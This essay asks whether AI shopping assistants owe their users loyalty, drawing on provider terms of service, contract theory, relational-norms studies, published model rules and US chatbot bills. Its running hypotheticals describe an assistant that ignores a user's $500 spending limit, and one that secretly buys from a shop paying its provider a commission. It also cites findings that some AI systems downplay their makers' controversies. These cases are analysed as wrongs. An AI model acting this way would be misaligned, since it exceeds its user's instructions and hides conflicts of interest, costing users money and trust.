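Before Oskar could ask his assistant to buy a record player, he had to accept the provider's terms of service, the contract it writes for all its users. If that contract sets out what the provider owes him, there is less reason to ask what the provider promised in its advertising or how the assistant's design encouraged him to trust it.

### What the contracts say

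OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026. They incorporate the company's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, which include rules for Dots. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain have a different main contract, the *Europe Terms of Use*. Users of Claude, a rival assistant, accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which took effect on 8 October 2025.

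| | OpenAI, outside Europe | OpenAI, Europe | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acting in the user's interest | No promise | No promise of loyalty, but promises "reasonable skill and care" | No promise |
| Relying on the assistant | Not as the only source of truth or in place of professional advice | The same | Not without independently confirming accuracy |
| Responsibility for its actions | The user, including for purchases | The user, including for purchases | The user, for "all Actions" |
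| Sellers paying for preference | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Changing the terms | 30 days' notice if the change materially harms users | The same, and only for the future | At its discretion; continued use counts as agreement |
| Changing the product | Allowed; notice and a refund if it closes the service | No promise to keep the "current form" | Allowed at any time without notice |
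| Most it will pay a consumer | A year's fees or $100, whichever is more | No fixed limit | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more |

The silence about sellers matters because OpenAI sells advertising under a separate contract with advertisers, its *Advertising Terms* (2026). Oskar isn't a party to that contract, so he has no say in what it allows.

The clause that makes users responsible for what Dots do doesn't rule out a duty of loyalty. A restaurant has to pay for the wine that its buyer Priya orders, and she still owes the restaurant loyalty. Both companies describe the assistant as acting "on your behalf", which is how American law describes an agent. Their contracts don't mention loyalty, an agent's main duty, but the law imposed that duty on Priya even though her contract didn't mention it either.

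The clause matters more when the assistant overspends. Suppose it ignores Oskar's $500 limit and spends $900, so that he loses $400. Under OpenAI's rules, he is responsible for the transaction and must watch his accounts and report errors promptly to his bank. If the bank won't help and he can show that OpenAI was at fault, he can recover at most $240 after a year of paying $20 a month, unless the law where he lives provides otherwise.

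Both American contracts also contain a clause that bears directly on hybrid views. Courts may fill gaps in an agreement by looking at "trade usage", meaning practices that people in a trade regularly follow, or at a "course of dealing", meaning the habits of the two parties. OpenAI and Anthropic disclaim any warranty that arises from either. In effect, they are trying to stop a practice from determining part of their duties. But a warranty is a promise about the product, such as that it will work properly, so the clause covers an unreliable assistant more clearly than a disloyal one.

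Even in their own contracts, providers don't choose all the terms. OpenAI promises skill and care to users in France but sells the same product "as is" to users in the United States, most likely because of consumer law. British law, for example, puts a duty of reasonable care and skill into every consumer contract for services, and a business can't remove it.

### What someone agrees to by clicking

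Terms of service are standard-form contracts, which one side writes and the other can only accept or reject. Few people read them. In an experiment published in 2018, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a social network that didn't exist. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would have taken about 15 minutes to read, and 93% accepted them. Of the students, 98% missed clauses that let the site pass their data to employers and the National Security Agency and required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

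People might read the terms more carefully before connecting a bank card than before joining a free website. But a careful Dots user would have to read several documents, and the rules about purchases are in section 14 of the second.

Nobody thinks the students owed NameDrop a child. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn offered an explanation in 1960. In his view, customers given a standard form specifically agree to the few terms they bargained over and to the general type of deal, rather than to each clause. They also give "blanket assent" to the company's other terms, as long as those terms aren't unreasonable and don't undercut what the customer specifically agreed to.

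Oskar didn't bargain over anything, but he picked a plan and knew he was getting an assistant to run his errands. On Llewellyn's theory, he probably accepted the billing dates and the choice of California law without reading about them. His acceptance wouldn't cover a clause that let the assistant take secret payments from sellers, because that would undermine its job of running his errands.

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin thinks even this gives standard forms too much credit. In her book *Boilerplate*, she describes how lawyers have stretched the idea of consent from real agreement to blanket assent to mere notice that some terms exist. She argues that knowing there is fine print isn't the same as agreeing to give up a right it takes away. Anthropic's contract for customers of its Irish company is an example of this stretching, since it applies to people who agree to it or, "in the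 absence of such agreement", to people who use the service.

Radin's criticism is strongest for terms like OpenAI's class action waiver, under which American users give up the right to sue as a group. It is weaker where users have a real choice. For example, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that users could choose whether the company trained its models on their conversations. The terms that followed allow this training unless the user opts out, and in a few cases even then. A user who finds this setting and leaves it on has agreed to the training in a way that hardly anyone has agreed to the waiver.

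Bagchi (2019) argues in *Voluntary Obligation and Contract* that voluntariness is a matter of degree, and that a promise is more voluntary the more it reflects the values and plans of the person who makes it. She imagines three farmers who promise to help with their neighbours' harvests. The first needs the neighbours' help in return and has no other way to get it. The second hates to see crops go to waste, and the third enjoys hard work and wants to be a good neighbour. All three promises are voluntary and binding, but we learn much less about the first farmer from his promise, since almost anyone in his position would have made it.

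Bagchi argues that contracts are usually among the least voluntary promises, because people make them to meet material needs or to fulfill a moral duty they already had, such as giving something back for what they receive. Judges and legislators defer to contracts largely because they consider them voluntary. Bagchi therefore concludes that judges and legislators should adjust how much they defer, though she doesn't think this makes contracts any less binding.

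Oskar doesn't need an assistant to eat, so his choice to adopt one may be fairly voluntary even by Bagchi's standard. It reflects something about him, perhaps that he hates shopping. His acceptance of the limit on damages reflects almost nothing about him, because everyone who wants the product accepts it. This suggests extending her argument from whole contracts to single clauses, and deferring more to his choice of an assistant than to the terms that came with it.

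Bagchi also doubts that offering more types of contract, as Dagan and Heller recommend, would help most people. A worker can choose a better type of job only if she can afford to take lower pay. Similarly, if a provider charged extra for an assistant that took no money from sellers, the option would mainly help users with money to spare.

### When the provider changes the relationship

Terms of service can also change after someone accepts them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October, announced new rules for users from 12 November, which are part of the consumer contract. Anthropic describes most of the changes as clarifications, but the update also adds controls for when Claude takes physical actions on its own and addresses abusive behaviour towards Anthropic's models. Someone who joined in 2024 may therefore have duties that she didn't have then.

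Norma Walton's marriage also changed after she entered it, but a legislature made the change, not her husband. A provider is a party to the relationship and can have its own reasons for changing it. According to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI’s Privacy Policy and Ads Principles seem at odds*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising "a last resort" in May 2024. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that subscribers to its cheap Go plan would see ads in ChatGPT.

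Changes to the assistant itself can matter more than changes to the contract. In February 2023, Luka removed sexual roleplay from Replika, its AI companion app, without disclosing the change. Users who had talked to their companions for months or years now described them as "cold" or "a different person". The share of posts about mental health in the users' online community rose roughly fivefold after the update. Lange cites research in which active users of a companion app reported feeling closer to it than to their closest human friend.

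Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the trouble goes deeper than a badly handled update. His argument is roughly this:

1. Someone who deliberately leads others to rely on him has obligations about what he has led them to expect.
2. Providers design companions to make users expect what they would expect from a friend, including commitment and the chance to put things right after a betrayal.
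3. A friend can meet these expectations because she controls her own behaviour and can answer for it.
4. A companion can't, because the provider can rewrite it from outside the relationship.
5. So there is a serious moral reason against designing companions this way, though other considerations could outweigh it.

Lange answers the objection that outsiders have power over many relationships by comparing a companion's provider with parents who employ a nanny. The parents can ask her to be gentler with their child at mealtimes, but they can't rewrite her temperament. If they want a different temperament, they have to hire a different person, and the child will notice. When a provider replaces a companion's personality, the new one keeps the old one's name and memories.

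Lange is right that Replika users could not get an explanation from the companion, which hadn't decided anything. But they could complain to Luka, and complaining worked to some extent. Reuters reported in March 2023 that Luka had restored the old version for people who had joined before February. In April 2025, OpenAI likewise withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, within days of releasing it. Users got back much of what they had lost, even though, as Lange would rightly say, a reversal is only another decision by a company that could change its mind again.

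His argument seems weaker when he applies it to errand-running assistants that people come to depend on over months. Oskar expects his assistant to go on shopping for him and not for somebody else, and the provider can easily meet that expectation. He doesn't expect it to apologise to him. Only some changes would wrong him, such as an update that starts favouring sellers who pay.

Anthropic's terms treat continued use after a change in the contract as agreement. That is reasonable evidence of agreement if users know about the change and can easily leave. But Lange points out that people who carry on after an undisclosed change to the assistant have not chosen the new version as they chose the original. Even with notice, leaving after a year may mean losing a history and a set of routines that no other assistant has. He recommends that providers give advance notice and reasons, let users take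 their history with them where possible, and allow time to move, which would make staying better evidence of agreement.

### Should the terms have the last word?

A provider could use its contract to answer the argument that it owes its users loyalty:

1. A company owes a user loyalty only if it undertook to be loyal.
2. The terms of service are the only place where it says what it undertakes, and the only thing the user agreed to.
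3. The terms don't mention loyalty, and they say that they are the entire agreement.
4. So the company owes the user no loyalty.

This voluntarist argument is fairer than it may sound. The provider would bear the duty, and it wrote down what it was willing to do. A company with millions of customers also needs to know what it might owe them, and its subscriptions are cheap partly because it has limited its risks. If every user's impression of an advertisement created duties, no one could know those duties in advance.

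The second step is the weak one, because OpenAI also tells people what it undertakes to do when it advertises that Dots will "get things done your way", and many more people see the advertisement than read the terms. If advertisements count, the duties they create depend on how an ordinary customer would understand the claim, not on each user's private impressions. American regulators already judge advertising this way, and they don't let a company correct a misleading claim in small print.

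The provider can also rewrite the terms. If the terms alone fixed its duties, it could promise loyalty in January and withdraw the promise in March with 30 days' notice. A cook can also end her duties by giving two weeks' notice, but her employer notices when she leaves. A provider can change its terms and keep its customers, most of whom will not know that they have lost anything.

The terms can't fully define the relationship, and Lange thinks a disclaimer can't cancel even part of what the product invites people to expect. He imagines a financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust, and whose contract says that "no fiduciary relationship is intended". He holds that the adviser's conduct has created obligations which that sentence doesn't remove, and that a company's terms of service likewise don't remove the obligations its product's design creates.

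This seems right about disclaimers that hardly anyone reads. Tom told the care home's manager to her face that he was going to sleep through his shifts. If he had instead written it in tiny letters under his signature, he couldn't have said later that she had agreed. A provider that puts its refusal in a document it knows people skip is more like Tom in this second case.

But Lange's claim is too broad if it covers every disclaimer. A warning that an assistant makes mistakes gives users accurate information about what it can do, and if they see it often enough, it changes what they can reasonably expect. But it doesn't disclose that the assistant may work for someone else. A provider that wanted permission for that would have to ask in a way that people notice. For example, it could tell Oskar on the payment screen that it earns a commission if he buys this record player for $450, and that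 another shop has the same model for $425. If he still bought it, he couldn't fairly complain that the assistant was disloyal.

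## Is there a social practice that fixes an assistant's loyalty?

If the terms of service don't settle what a provider owes its users, a hybrid view needs something else to settle it. The law settles most of what spouses owe each other, and custom settles some of what friends owe. But few people had an assistant that could shop for them before 2026, so a custom for assistants has had very little time to form.

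### What would show that a practice exists

To show that a practice fixes the loyalty of AI assistants, we would want evidence of:

- **Shared expectations.** Users and providers broadly agree about whose interests an assistant should put first, and each side knows that the other agrees.
- **Criticism.** When an assistant falls short, people blame the provider, and others think the blame is fair.
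- **Stability.** The expectations stay roughly the same when someone switches to another product or installs an update.

The rule against kickbacks for buyers like Priya meets all these tests. She, the restaurant's owner and the wine merchant all know she shouldn't secretly accept a weekend in Bordeaux. The owner would be angry if she did, and nobody would find that strange. If she took a job at a hotel, her new employer wouldn't need to explain the rule.

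A shared prediction is not enough. Most people expect to get junk mail but don't think anyone owes it to them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart similarly distinguished habits from rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Half a town may go to the cinema on Saturdays, but nobody criticises a neighbour who stays at home. Criticism is therefore especially useful evidence, because it shows that people think someone ought to do something, not merely that they expect it.

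### How Americans judge human relationships

A practice for assistants wouldn't have to be new. People already know roughly what employees, sellers and friends owe them, and they may apply the same expectations to software. The relational norms model, which a group of psychologists developed for human relationships, is an attempt to measure such expectations. It describes each relationship by how far people think it should serve four functions:

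- **Care:** helping someone because they need it, without expecting a particular benefit in return
- **Transaction:** exchanging benefits and keeping track of them, so that both people gain
- **Hierarchy:** coordinating two people when one has authority over the other
- **Mating:** finding and keeping a sexual partner

In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked a nationally representative sample of 423 Americans to rate 20 common relationships on these functions. The researchers called transaction "reciprocity" and defined it slightly differently, as coordination between people of similar status. The table gives the average ratings for three of the relationships. A negative number means people thought the relationship should not serve that function.

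| Relationship | Care | Transaction | Hierarchy | Mating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romantic partners | 92 | 85 | −14 | 95 |
| Housemates | 25 | 87 | −4 | −52 |
| Boss and employee | 8 | 29 | 85 | −92 |

Participants disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. The standard deviation of the care ratings for bosses and employees was about 50 points, so probably many participants thought that bosses and employees should look after each other and many thought that they shouldn't. They agreed much more about who gives the orders. Even in a relationship as old as employment, people share some expectations and not others.

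A second study tested whether these expectations predict moral judgements. Fifteen trained judges rated how much each of 86 actions would undermine each function, and an algorithm picked three actions per function. The researchers then asked 1,320 other Americans how wrong these 12 actions would be in ten of the relationships. The first group's expectations predicted the second group's judgements better than blood ties, social closeness or interdependence did. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024) later reversed one detail in *Author Correction*, reporting that people judged an action more harshly when it undermined several functions at once rather than only one.

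This is good evidence that human relationships have practices, at least in the United States, because people's expectations matched what they were ready to criticise. It is less direct evidence about loyalty, which isn't one of the model's four functions and has no separate score. A buyer who takes a kickback arguably fails at transaction, because he takes more than his employer agreed to pay him, and at hierarchy, because he puts his own preference above his instructions.

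### Which expectations carry over to AI

In 2025 a much larger group of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and AI researchers applied the model to software. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, expect people to carry over many human norms when an AI system fills a familiar role. Someone who would give orders to a human assistant will find it natural to give them to an AI assistant, and someone who wouldn't flirt with a human teacher will probably find it odd to flirt with an AI one. But AI systems differ from people in ways that affect each function:

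- **Care.** An AI system can help at any hour without getting tired, but it has no concern for the user's own sake, and its help may stop when the user stops paying.
- **Transaction.** The AI needs nothing in return. The real exchange is between the user and the provider, though a user may feel that he ought to repay the assistant with more data or money.
- **Hierarchy.** An AI system can take orders, but it probably can't have legitimate authority over anyone, because it can't take responsibility for its decisions.
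- **Mating.** The AI can only simulate attraction and attachment.

For an assistant that runs errands, hierarchy carries over most easily, since the user gives instructions and the assistant follows them. Care carries over less easily. Earp and colleagues point out that users may be disappointed if a provider reminds them that a companion's concern depends on its programming. Without the reminder, they may believe that the companion has their interests at heart and tell it more than they otherwise would.

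They also stress that these relationships are "layered", because a provider stands behind almost every assistant. They compare the provider to the insurance company behind a doctor, which may have different interests from both the doctor and the patient. The comparison is helpful but a little discouraging for anyone who wants to borrow a norm of loyalty, because patients expect their doctors to put them first but mostly expect insurers to pay what the policy covers. If users come to see providers much like insurers, they could expect an assistant to be attentive without expecting the company to be loyal.

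The provider's control also makes it hard to meet the stability test. Earp and colleagues describe the 2023 Replika update as a change in relational norms, because companions that had followed norms of both care and mating then followed only the norm of care. Luka, Replika's provider, changed what users could expect of their companions with that one update, whereas a husband cannot by himself change what people expect of husbands.

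Even where norms do carry over, we can't use the model to show that they should. Earp and colleagues say it describes people's expectations but doesn't determine whether those expectations are desirable. They also expect the norms for AI to change as people get used to it.

### What people expect of assistants

There is little evidence about AI assistants themselves. The obvious experiment would be to describe a conflict between a user and the provider, an operator or the public, and ask people whose side the assistant should take, but researchers seem to have asked mostly other questions. The title of one article on the subject, *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, is a fair summary of the state of the research.

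The larger surveys don't cover whom a system should serve. For example, *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about features such as safety and fairness. It found more uniform attitudes among the Americans and suggests that greater exposure to AI may consolidate people's expectations. If so, expectations about loyalty could also become more settled as more people use assistants.

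Two marketing companies have surveyed Americans about AI shopping agents. MediaPost's *Horizon* reports that 68% of consumers surveyed believed the agents may not act in their best interests. The respondents were 1,000 "AI-active" Americans, according to Chain Store Age, so they may not be typical. In Quad's survey, only 39% of Americans trusted AI agents to make everyday purchases for them, and 75% said they would trust the agents less if money from brands swayed their recommendations (Russell, in *Trust, privacy concerns holding back consumers from AI shopping tool adoption*).

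The 68% figure is a prediction, compatible with almost any view of what agents owe people. A client who suspects that his lawyer is cheating him may still think the lawyer has a duty not to. The 75% figure is more useful because it suggests that most people see paid recommendations as a defect. But people also trust a television advertisement less than a friend's advice, and they don't usually think the advertiser has wronged them.

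Evidence that people criticize AI for disloyalty is mixed. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) asked people to judge several kinds of AI misconduct, including a "betrayal" in which an AI used what people typed to improve itself. Those who objected mostly said the users hadn't consented or couldn't tell what was happening to their data. Five participants thought the user should have known better, and no participant described the case as a matter of loyalty.

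This is only weak evidence against a practice of loyalty. Using someone's text for training does that person no obvious harm, unlike spending an extra $25 of his money. The study's questions were also about the AI's behaviour, and people may find it strange to call software disloyal even if they would readily call a company disloyal.

People who use AI companions seem even less sure what the rules are. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes these relationships as being in a "normative vacuum", without established conventions about what is acceptable. Users wondered, for example, whether loyalty and exclusivity could apply to a partner who isn't human. These questions are mostly about what users owe their companions or their human partners, so we can't infer from them whether someone who hands an assistant a bank card is equally unsure about what he may expect.

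Some clearer criticism comes from researchers. Erickson suggests that Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, could remind users who ask about Musk that it is unlikely to be neutral. He proposes that an assistant should disclose a conflict of interest whenever a reasonable person would consider it compromised. This test makes sense only if reasonable people already share some idea of what an uncompromised assistant would do. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems downplay their own creators' controversies more than other people's. Their title implies that loyalty to the company is a fault, which would make little sense if nobody expected assistants to behave otherwise. But the views of a few academics don't show that the public shares this expectation.

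### What providers say their assistants will do

Several companies publish rules or principles for how their models should behave. Finke and Casper quote four of them, and they differ a good deal:

| Company | What it has published |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The assistant must never steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" |
| Anthropic | It does not want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests" when deciding how to help users |
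| xAI | Grok is a "truth-seeking" assistant |
| DeepSeek | The technology "itself is neutral", and risks come from how people apply it |

Under OpenAI's rule, which is in its Model Spec, concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints count as steering. Anthropic's statement is in Claude's constitution. Both come close to a duty of loyalty. A promise to seek the truth is different, because an assistant could tell Oskar only the truth about a record player and still choose the shop that paid the assistant's maker. DeepSeek's statement resembles what a hammer manufacturer might say. So a user who switches between these products can't rely on the same commitment in each.

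Some of these rules protect users from operators. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever an operator instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help them with, so that they can look elsewhere, and it shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

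These protections work like mandatory terms for an operator. A travel company that builds a booking assistant on Claude, for example, can't remove them. But they don't bind Anthropic in the same way, since Anthropic wrote them and can change them.

OpenAI's rule may not cover a hidden instruction to favor one seller. It forbids an agenda of the assistant's "own", and an operator could argue that this agenda is the operator's. Riedl and Desai worry about this sort of instruction. A less literal reading of the rule would cover it, because the assistant conceals the same facts from the user whoever benefits.

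So the published rules are better evidence of what two companies have committed themselves to than of a social practice. Users had no part in writing them, and other providers haven't adopted them. The rules can still create duties. If an advertisement can commit a provider to something, so can a public statement that its assistant won't favour the company. But such a duty fits ordinary voluntarism, because the company chooses what to promise.

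### What legislatures have done

The law could fix an assistant's loyalty even if custom doesn't, but the chatbot laws that American states have passed mostly deal with other dangers. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state legislation, listed more than 80 entries on 20 May 2026. Eight had become law, and most of those protect minors from extreme harms. Only one bill was in the category "Duty of Loyalty", although the tracker focuses on children and could miss bills about shopping or finance.

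The new laws typically make companies disclose that users are talking to an AI. New York and Washington also require reminders every three hours in long conversations, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets individuals sue. IAPP notes that the law's definition of a companion is broad enough to cover an ordinary company's chatbot if the company designed it to build a lasting relationship with customers. But Oskar would not learn who funds his assistant from a reminder that it is software.

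The bill in Public Citizen's loyalty category is North Carolina's Senate Bill 624 (2025). It would license chatbots that deal substantially with health information and require chatbots to prioritise users' best interests. Wake Forest Law Review's *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in March 2026.

A newer bill in the same state, Senate Bill 963, has a detailed text. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), a company could not process data or design chatbots in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. The duty would cover companies with revenue above $100,000 a year or more than 5,000 monthly users for much of the year. It has several more specific parts, including these:

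- putting users' safety first in an emergency
- preventing emotional dependence, if the chatbot is a companion or offers emotional support
- not influencing users towards results that are against their best interests
- collecting only the information that a legitimate purpose requires

The bill went to the Senate's rules committee on 4 May 2026. Another attempt, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), would have added a duty of loyalty for chatbots to a different bill, but the document is marked "TABLED".

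The structure of Senate Bill 963 is close to a hybrid view. The legislature would write the duties, but companies would have to set them out in clear terms of service, and users would have to actively consent before the agreement took effect. Any material change would require fresh consent. This process is a little like signing the declaration for a covenant marriage. Oddly, a company that never presented such terms might argue that it never acquired the duties. A court would then have to decide whether the legislature meant the contract to create the duties or only to explain them.

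The most important federal proposal is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act. It would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, on the same terms as if they used the platform themselves. According to a summary from Warner's office (2026), these agents would "act with a duty of loyalty to their user". PYMNTS reports that a platform's own agent would owe the consumer a duty of care.

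Under the June draft, independent bodies could certify agents. The provider of a certified agent would be presumed to be complying with its duties unless evidence showed otherwise, according to Biometric Update. A provider that broke its duties could lose its registration. Warner has since turned the draft into a bill, number 5051, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as one of the first serious federal efforts to regulate agents for consumers. The bill is not yet law, and Tech Policy Press noted that some of what the draft depends on doesn't exist yet.

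In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care wouldn't replace a duty of loyalty, because a company can take care not to injure its users while still earning money from steering their purchases. Depending on its wording, the bill could also stop North Carolina from creating a duty of loyalty.

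Some consumer groups prefer to treat chatbots as products. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law that would make companies liable for injuries their chatbots cause, even if the companies had taken reasonable care. It would also stop companies from using someone's conversations to choose which products to advertise to them. It requires "affirmative consent" for several purposes, and accepting general terms of use or continuing to use the product would not count. The model law could protect users from many of the same abuses as a duty of loyalty would, without anyone having to decide whether a provider is more like a lawyer or a shop.

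These bills are weak evidence that a practice already exists. Legislators sometimes write down what people already expect, but they also create duties because they want people to expect something that nobody yet provides. If one of the loyalty bills passed, the law would fix a provider's loyalty much as it fixes Priya's, and a hybrid view would no longer need a separate custom.

### Are providers writing the rules they would be judged by?

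Until then, a critic could say that any practice that develops will mostly be the providers' own work:

1. A practice can limit what a company may do only if the company can't easily reshape the practice to suit itself.
2. Providers write the published rules for their assistants, and users learn what to expect largely from using the products.
3. Providers can change both the rules and the products whenever they like.
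4. So a practice that grew up around assistants couldn't do much to limit providers.

Lange makes a related contrast with teachers and doctors, who can't set or revise the terms of their relationships alone.

A defender of the practice can reply that professions also began by writing their own rules. The American Medical Association adopted a code of ethics in 1847, and the American Bar Association adopted one in 1908. Few people now conclude that a doctor's duties to her patients are whatever doctors find convenient.

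The history is less flattering than this reply suggests. The code of 1847 required patients to obey their doctors promptly and without question. Bar associations published minimum fees until the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975) that such a schedule broke competition law. The professions' rules became better standards partly because courts, legislatures and patients took some control away from the people who wrote them. Earp and colleagues give the example of medical decisions, where the norm has moved in recent decades from "doctor knows best" towards doctors and patients deciding together.

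Even in 1850, a doctor couldn't amend her association's code by herself, and the code applied to her competitors too. A provider's rules apply only to its own products, and it can change them without anyone's agreement. The reply would be much stronger if several providers adopted common rules and an outside body could punish those who broke them.

Still, the critic's second step is only partly true. Users don't learn everything from the product, because they already know what they would think of a human assistant who accepted money from a shop. Outsiders have also started to quote providers' words against them. Finke and Casper, for example, open a paper about biased assistants with the companies' promises. Once people regularly do this, a company can't drop a promise without others noticing.

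Providers might still weaken these expectations. If every assistant took hidden commissions for ten years, users might stop being surprised by them, and some might stop objecting. Defenders of loyalty could then no longer appeal to what everyone expects. That wouldn't make the commissions fair, since a settled practice can still be unfair to people.

### A shop that pays commission

Oskar's record player shows how the possible standards differ. Suppose the shop charging $450 pays the provider $27 for each sale, and the one charging $425 pays nothing. The assistant buys from the more expensive shop without mentioning the payment.

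| Standard | If nobody tells Oskar | If the provider tells him first and he agrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terms of service | Nothing clearly forbids it | Allowed |
| Norms for a human buyer | Wrong | Allowed |
| Norms for a price-comparison site | Doubtful | Allowed |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules | Apparently wrong | Probably allowed |
| Statutes | No specific duty of loyalty yet; the loyalty bills would probably forbid it | Depends on the final text |

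The terms protect Oskar least, and borrowed norms give different answers depending on which human relationship we borrow from. In the 2021 study, bosses and employees belonged to a group of relationships with very unequal authority, while customers and sellers belonged to one based on exchange between equals. A shopping assistant resembles both, since it takes orders like an employee but comes from a company selling something. An employee who took the $27 would clearly have wronged Oskar, whereas a seller may keep quiet about its profit margin.

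Online shopping also has its own customs. Many comparison and hotel-booking sites earn commission from the businesses they list, and most people who know this still use them. A provider could say that its assistant is just a more convenient version of such a site. That comparison would hold if the assistant had shown Oskar both shops and their prices and let him choose, but it made the choice and spent his money. There is a long-standing practice for people who do that on someone else's behalf, and it is the one that governs Priya. A provider that offers to do the buying has arguably entered this practice, even if no practice specific to AI exists yet.

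Under the published rules, much depends on who receives the money. If OpenAI's assistant concealed the cheaper offer to earn OpenAI a $27 commission, that would be hard to reconcile with the company's rule against steering. If Claude did the same for Anthropic, it would be privileging Anthropic's interests. If an operator received the commission, the passages about the provider's interests would not apply directly, and the user would have to rely on the broader protections against operators.

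The bills aren't a perfect fit either. Senate Bill 963 forbids only significant conflicts, and a court might not consider $25 significant, though it could take a different view of a system designed to do this in millions of purchases. The bill also defines best interests by what happens when users entrust a company with "data, labor, or attention". That list omits money, perhaps because the drafters were thinking of chatbots rather than assistants that make purchases. The AI AGENT Act is aimed at shopping and would suit Oskar's case better.

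Suppose that both shops charge $425, and the assistant chooses the one that pays commission. Oskar loses nothing, so Senate Bill 963 probably wouldn't forbid the choice. Users of a comparison site might not care. But Priya would still have to tell the restaurant's owner if she took money from one of two equally cheap merchants. The practice for human buyers therefore supports Oskar's complaint, but it is much less likely that most users would agree that he has one.
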